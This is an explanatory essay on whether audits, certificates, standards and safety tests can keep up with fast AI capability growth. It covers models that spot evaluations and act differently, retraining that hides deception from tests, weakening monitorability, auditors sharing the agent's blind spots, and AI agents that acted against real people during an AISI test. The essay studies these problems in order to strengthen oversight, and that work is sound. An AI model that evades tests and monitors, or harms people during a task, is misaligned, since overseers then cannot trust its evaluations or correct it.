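- Safety progress extends the range, for example through better control of a model's motives or tighter limits on what it can do.
- Risk evaluation tracks the frontier and the range, and forecasts where the next step would put them.
- Capability restraint holds development back when the next step would leave the range. It may come from a company's own caution, an agreement between companies, or a law.

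Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the path is clear. Safety progress helps little if either of the other two is missing.

Technical research produces most of the safety progress and most of the tests that auditors and certifiers use to evaluate risk. Liability and licensing give developers reasons to hold back. The technical and institutional programmes both depend on risk evaluation, so a test that stops working weakens both.

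Carlsmith's model has no numbers, so this example uses invented ones to illustrate why speed matters. Suppose the frontier stands at 100 and the range reaches 110. If the frontier rises by 5 points a month and the range by 3, the frontier leaves the range after five months. If evaluators take three months to detect this, the frontier is 6 points outside by the time they do. If the frontier instead rises by 10 points a month, it leaves the range after about six weeks and is 21 points outside when they detect it.

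overshoot = evaluators' delay × (monthly rise of the frontier − monthly rise of the range)

Doubling the speed of capability growth makes the overshoot three and a half times as large. Safety research, quicker audits and a speed limit would each reduce it. The formula is optimistic, though, because it assumes that the evaluators get the right answer and that development stops as soon as they do.

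Carlsmith acknowledges that real capability has many dimensions and that no sharp line separates safe from unsafe. Each developer also has its own frontier and range, so one can be careful while a rival is not. How fast research can extend the range depends partly on technical facts, such as which kinds of training make models scheme.

### Tests that stop working

Researchers can only test a safety method on models that exist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that it is often hard to tell whether results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. People who want faster development cite this difficulty, because safety researchers would get stronger models to study sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still reject racing, partly because it leaves less time for caution and for society to adapt. Both sides can agree that a method needs checking again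 on each generation of models, so a probe that detected deception in last year's model would need to be tested on this year's.

A test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Korzekwa's simulated organisms evolved to pass their test, and an essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog warns of similar selection pressure on AI models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails a test for deception. Each round of retraining has a 30% chance of removing the fault, a 10% chance of hiding it from the test, and a 60% chance of changing nothing. If the developer retrains until the model passes, there is a 25% chance that the fault remains. If retraining a more capable model is as likely to hide the fault as to remove it, that chance is 50%. An auditor with a test that the developer has never trained against could still catch some of these models.

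Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations. The study, by the MATS research programme and Apollo Research, used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, ranging from simple chats to complex work by agents. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, compare the resulting change in behaviour to the Hawthorne effect, in which people act differently because they are being studied.

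Abdelnabi and Salem also found patterns inside models that correlate with this awareness, and used them to steer models towards or away from it. A tester could reduce a model's awareness and see whether it behaves worse. The remedy is promising, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the steering may have other effects.

These failures are dangerous because a safeguard that has stopped working can look the same as one that has nothing to detect.

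### The same question from a famous researcher

*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) gives the full results of Transluce's August 2026 experiment on how models adapt to the user's apparent identity. The researchers tested Claude models with 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The identity appeared only in background details, such as an email address and a note about the user's job.

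The models had to predict what they would do in an ethical dilemma, estimate their chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to requests that might be harmful. With well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems. Its grades out of 10 were 0.11 points lower.

Those averages are tiny, but the shifts for some people were much larger. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5 points less confident in its own predicted behaviour. It treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often than an ordinary user's, and those of the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often.

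Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell in 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Newer models did not consistently shift more than older ones, but most mentioned the user's identity less in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6 mentioned it in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, compared with less than 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among newer models, at 63%.

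Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these shifts, and several of their measures record what models said about themselves rather than what they did. The result matters more for test design, because many evaluations use invented names and companies and so could miss behaviour that only a real person or employer brings out. Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming a worse way to detect such behaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, find that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute expected.

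### Institutions that fall behind

An accurate audit can still come too late. Suppose an audit starts when a developer releases a model and takes three months. If the developer replaces the model after twelve months, the audit results are available for 75% of the model's life, but if the developer replaces it after four months, they are available for only 25%.

share of the model's life covered = 1 − (length of audit / life of model)

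The share of a model's life that a finished audit covers drops to zero once audits take as long as models last. Starting earlier helps a great deal. A three-month audit that starts two months before release would finish one month after it and cover the remaining 75% of a four-month life. But some testers told Axios in July that they were getting far less time with models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Rising computing costs were also making their work harder.

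Testing capacity can also disappear suddenly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during one of its tests. AISI reported the incident in August. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume. The pause was sensible because the institute needed tighter internet controls and live monitoring, but developers did not have to stop building models in the meantime.

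More money would not quickly produce more auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Chiodo also thinks that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that access to staff matters most. Talking to staff takes time, and they are busy building the next model.

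Standards and laws take longer than audits. The cases below show how much time passed between recognizing a need and responding to it.

| Case | Known need | Response | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European AI standards | Commission requests them in 2023 | One harmonised standard ready by October 2026 | About three years |
| Surprise inspections of European device makers | Inspectors discover the PIP implant fraud in 2010 | Law requires them in 2017 | Seven years |
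| Boeing 737 MAX | First crash in October 2018 | Grounding after the second crash in March 2019 | Over four months |

If developers replaced their models every four months, three years would be nine generations. The response to the 737 MAX took longer than one generation, even though the agency responsible could ground aircraft immediately. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

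Some legal remedies may also become less effective as models improve. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI. One covers COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, so a law requiring disclosure would let any competent statistician check it. If a frontier model behaves differently when tested, even publishing its weights would not establish how it behaves elsewhere. Rost was the only person who rated the six cases, and the most capable systems also had some of the weakest institutions, so the comparison cannot show that capability caused the problems.

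Liability goes out of date less easily than a standard because a court judges the harm that happened and doesn't need a list of dangers drawn up in advance. A developer also faces liability for a new model from its first day. But compensation comes after the injury, and rapid progress makes it more likely that the harm will exceed what the developer can pay.

Unlike a lawsuit, which draws attention to a failure, a certificate can go out of date unnoticed. It looks the same on a supplier's website after the model has changed, and if the hospital's managers do not check the version number, they will go on relying on it.

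### When the certifier misses more

The worst case is a technical failure inside an institution that people trust. In the earlier calculation of a certificate's value, 10% of AI systems were unsafe and the certifier refused 80% of those, so only 2.3% of certified systems were unsafe. Suppose new models recognise the certifier's tests, and the certifier now refuses only 20% of unsafe systems while still passing 95% of safe ones. Of 10,000 systems, it certifies 800 unsafe and 8,550 safe, so 8.6% of certified systems are unsafe.

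A rapid rise in capabilities could also make more systems unsafe to begin with.

| Unsafe share before certification | Unsafe share among certified systems if the certifier catches 80% | If it catches 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 17.4% |

The certifier can't distinguish weaker tests from a safer market by its refusal rate alone, so it might mistake one for the other. When it caught 80% of unsafe systems, it refused 12.5% of all applicants, including some safe ones. When it catches 20%, it refuses 6.5%. It would also refuse 6.5% if its tests still caught 80% and the unsafe share of the market had fallen from 10% to 2%. In that case only 0.4% of certified systems would be unsafe, about a twentieth of the real figure.

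One way to test a certifier is to submit systems with known faults and count how many it approves. This applies to the certifier the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed for warranted trust. The test works only as well as the planted faults resemble natural ones, and nobody knows what a naturally occurring hidden objective would look like. Still, missing most of the planted faults would show that the certifier had a problem.

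A weakened certificate can do more harm than no certificate if it leads more people to rely on AI. Suppose that 100 hospitals would use an insulin agent without a certificate and 1,000 would use a certified one. About 10 hospitals would get an unsafe agent if there were no certificate, compared with about 86 under the weakened certificate. The other 914 would get a safe agent they might otherwise have gone without. But the hospitals chose the certified agent because they believed that the risk was 2.3%, and some of them would not have used it had they known the risk was 8.6%.

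### AI auditors with the same blind spots

Auditors who cannot keep up may have AI do more of their reading. An AI auditor adds little if it misses the same errors as the agent it audits, and systems built on the same model often do.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, work out what this costs. Suppose an agent and its AI auditor each miss a share p of faults, and ρ measures how strongly their misses are correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Then:

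chance that both miss a fault = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each misses 10% of faults, the share missed by both is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1, in which case the auditor catches no additional faults.

Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, a panel of n auditors is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a larger panel would still be equivalent to fewer than 2. The hope on Anthropic's blog that no model could get past half a dozen different checks at once therefore depends on how much the checks differ.

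Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because some inputs were hard for everyone.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to disclose what they share with the system under audit, including the model family, tools and safety filters. They would grade each audit on this overlap, on who controls the auditor, and on whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three would be the overall grade. In one of their examples, a company audits its agent using its own staff, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs. The audit finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure illustrates the danger of auditing this way but doesn't measure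 any real audit, because it depends on values they assumed, including a 60% chance that the internal team reports what it finds.

Choosing an auditor built on a different model should help, but perhaps less than hoped. A study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 by the formula above. A person who repeats the most important checks is probably a better safeguard, because they share none of the agent's components. But people and models may still find the same cases difficult, and human checks bring back the shortage of auditors that AI was supposed to solve.

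### How the failures compare

The two programmes fail in different ways.

| | Technical methods | Institutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | One new model can defeat a method overnight | Audits may be out of date within weeks; laws and standards fall behind over years |
| Visibility | Often low, because a test that has stopped working still gives clean results | Higher, because anyone can compare the date and version on a certificate with the product; capture is harder to see |
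| Reversibility | A developer can withdraw a faulty model, but not one that someone has copied; a new method may take years to find | An authority can cancel a certificate in a day; rebuilding expertise and public trust takes years |
| Who bears the loss | People the model harms, and the developer as far as it can pay | People who relied on the certificate, injured people whose compensation falls short, and honest certifiers whose certificates lose value |

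The most important difference is probably how easily each failure can be noticed. A hospital can see for itself that its certificate covers last year's model and ask for a new one, but it can't tell that a test stopped detecting deception in March, and even the test's designers may not know.

Irreversible harm is mostly a risk of technical failure. If people lose control of a very capable model, improving the inspectorate a year later is too late. Institutional failure can contribute to such a loss of control, but it usually leaves time for somebody to object.

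### Faster audits and shorter certificates

Continuous auditing shortens the delay. If auditors who already know a company need only two weeks to check a new model, the audit would cover about 88% of the model's four-month life instead of 25%. But the deeper kinds of continuous audit that Brundage and colleagues describe are not yet feasible, and a test that models recognise gives wrong results however often auditors run it.

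Auditors could learn more from how models behave in real use. Chiodo wants them to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce objects that reviewing random interactions does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, because sampling works well for finding an insulin agent's mistakes but poorly for learning what a model might do when it first gets the chance to cause a disaster.

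Certificates that expire would stop people relying on old results. The simplest rule is that a certificate names one version of a model and lapses when the developer changes it. But if an audit takes three months and a new version comes out every four, a hospital that always used the newest version would have a valid certificate only one month in four. The hospital might do better to stay on an older certified version, as long as the developer keeps supplying it and fixes its security flaws.

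As a compromise, American regulators can approve a "predetermined change control plan" for a medical device that will change after it goes on sale, as Rost describes. The maker of an insulin agent might set out in advance which parts it will update and which tests each update must pass, and could then make routine changes without a new review. Such a plan suits a narrow device better than a change of the underlying frontier model, because nobody can list in advance what a new frontier model will be able to do.

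Expiry dates and faster audits would fix many institutional failures, but restoring a test that no longer works requires technical research or more time.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a way to gain some of that time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argues that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and slower frontier development overall.

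*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) examines the speed limit, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. An auditor who needed three months could just about finish within the longest wait. The restriction does not itself cover sales, so it would not give a hospital more time before the model reached the market.

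Anthropic has promised a shorter version for itself. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making future AI more capable. A three-month audit would be about 16% complete by then. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

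Gould and Bostock tested the proposal in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both simulated delays are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had written of gaining in September.

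The 126-day figure comes from one model of a future that nobody can predict well, and the timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Two months for evaluators to examine a model before it helps build its successor could be more useful than two months added at random, provided that their tests still work and someone can extend the wait if they find a fault.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that the risk can become very small only after many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland expects that a slowdown that long would require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate the agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits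 of AI are great, and safe development is possible.

The disagreement is largely about how far researchers are from reliable safety methods. Short waits combined with good audits might be enough if those methods are a year or two away, but a few months make little difference if they are ten years away. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith adds that a developer acting alone can slow down only by as much as its lead over its rivals if it wants to stay in front. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, would make it illegal to proceed unless a neutral third party had certified that a developer met clear safety standards, a rule that would last as long as the danger did, unlike a fixed wait.

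Restraint has risks too. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or let authoritarian governments gain ground. A badly run slowdown might also provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

### If progress is slow

Much of this changes if capabilities rise slowly. If a model lasts three years, the results of a three-month audit are available for 92% of that time. Europe would finish its standards while the systems they describe were still in use, courts would build up precedents, and universities could train auditors. Researchers would also have time to check old methods on each new model.

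Medical devices show that institutions can handle AI under these conditions. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, and Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong. Most of those devices do one narrow job that reviewers can still assess. None used generative AI, so the FDA's record did not yet cover systems that are harder to assess.

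Recent evidence from the frontier does not favour the slow view. According to Scientific American, Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. Code is an imperfect measure of research progress. Anthropic does not consider it inevitable that AI will improve itself without people, but says this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

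A more modest version of the slow view is easier to defend. A hospital that waited a year before adopting a new model could choose one that auditors had examined and other hospitals had used on thousands of patients. The institutions around it would then need to keep up only with year-old models. If the newer model is better, the hospital's patients would get somewhat worse doses for that year. Waiting also would not protect the hospital, or anyone else, from a model that did harm while its developer was still testing it.
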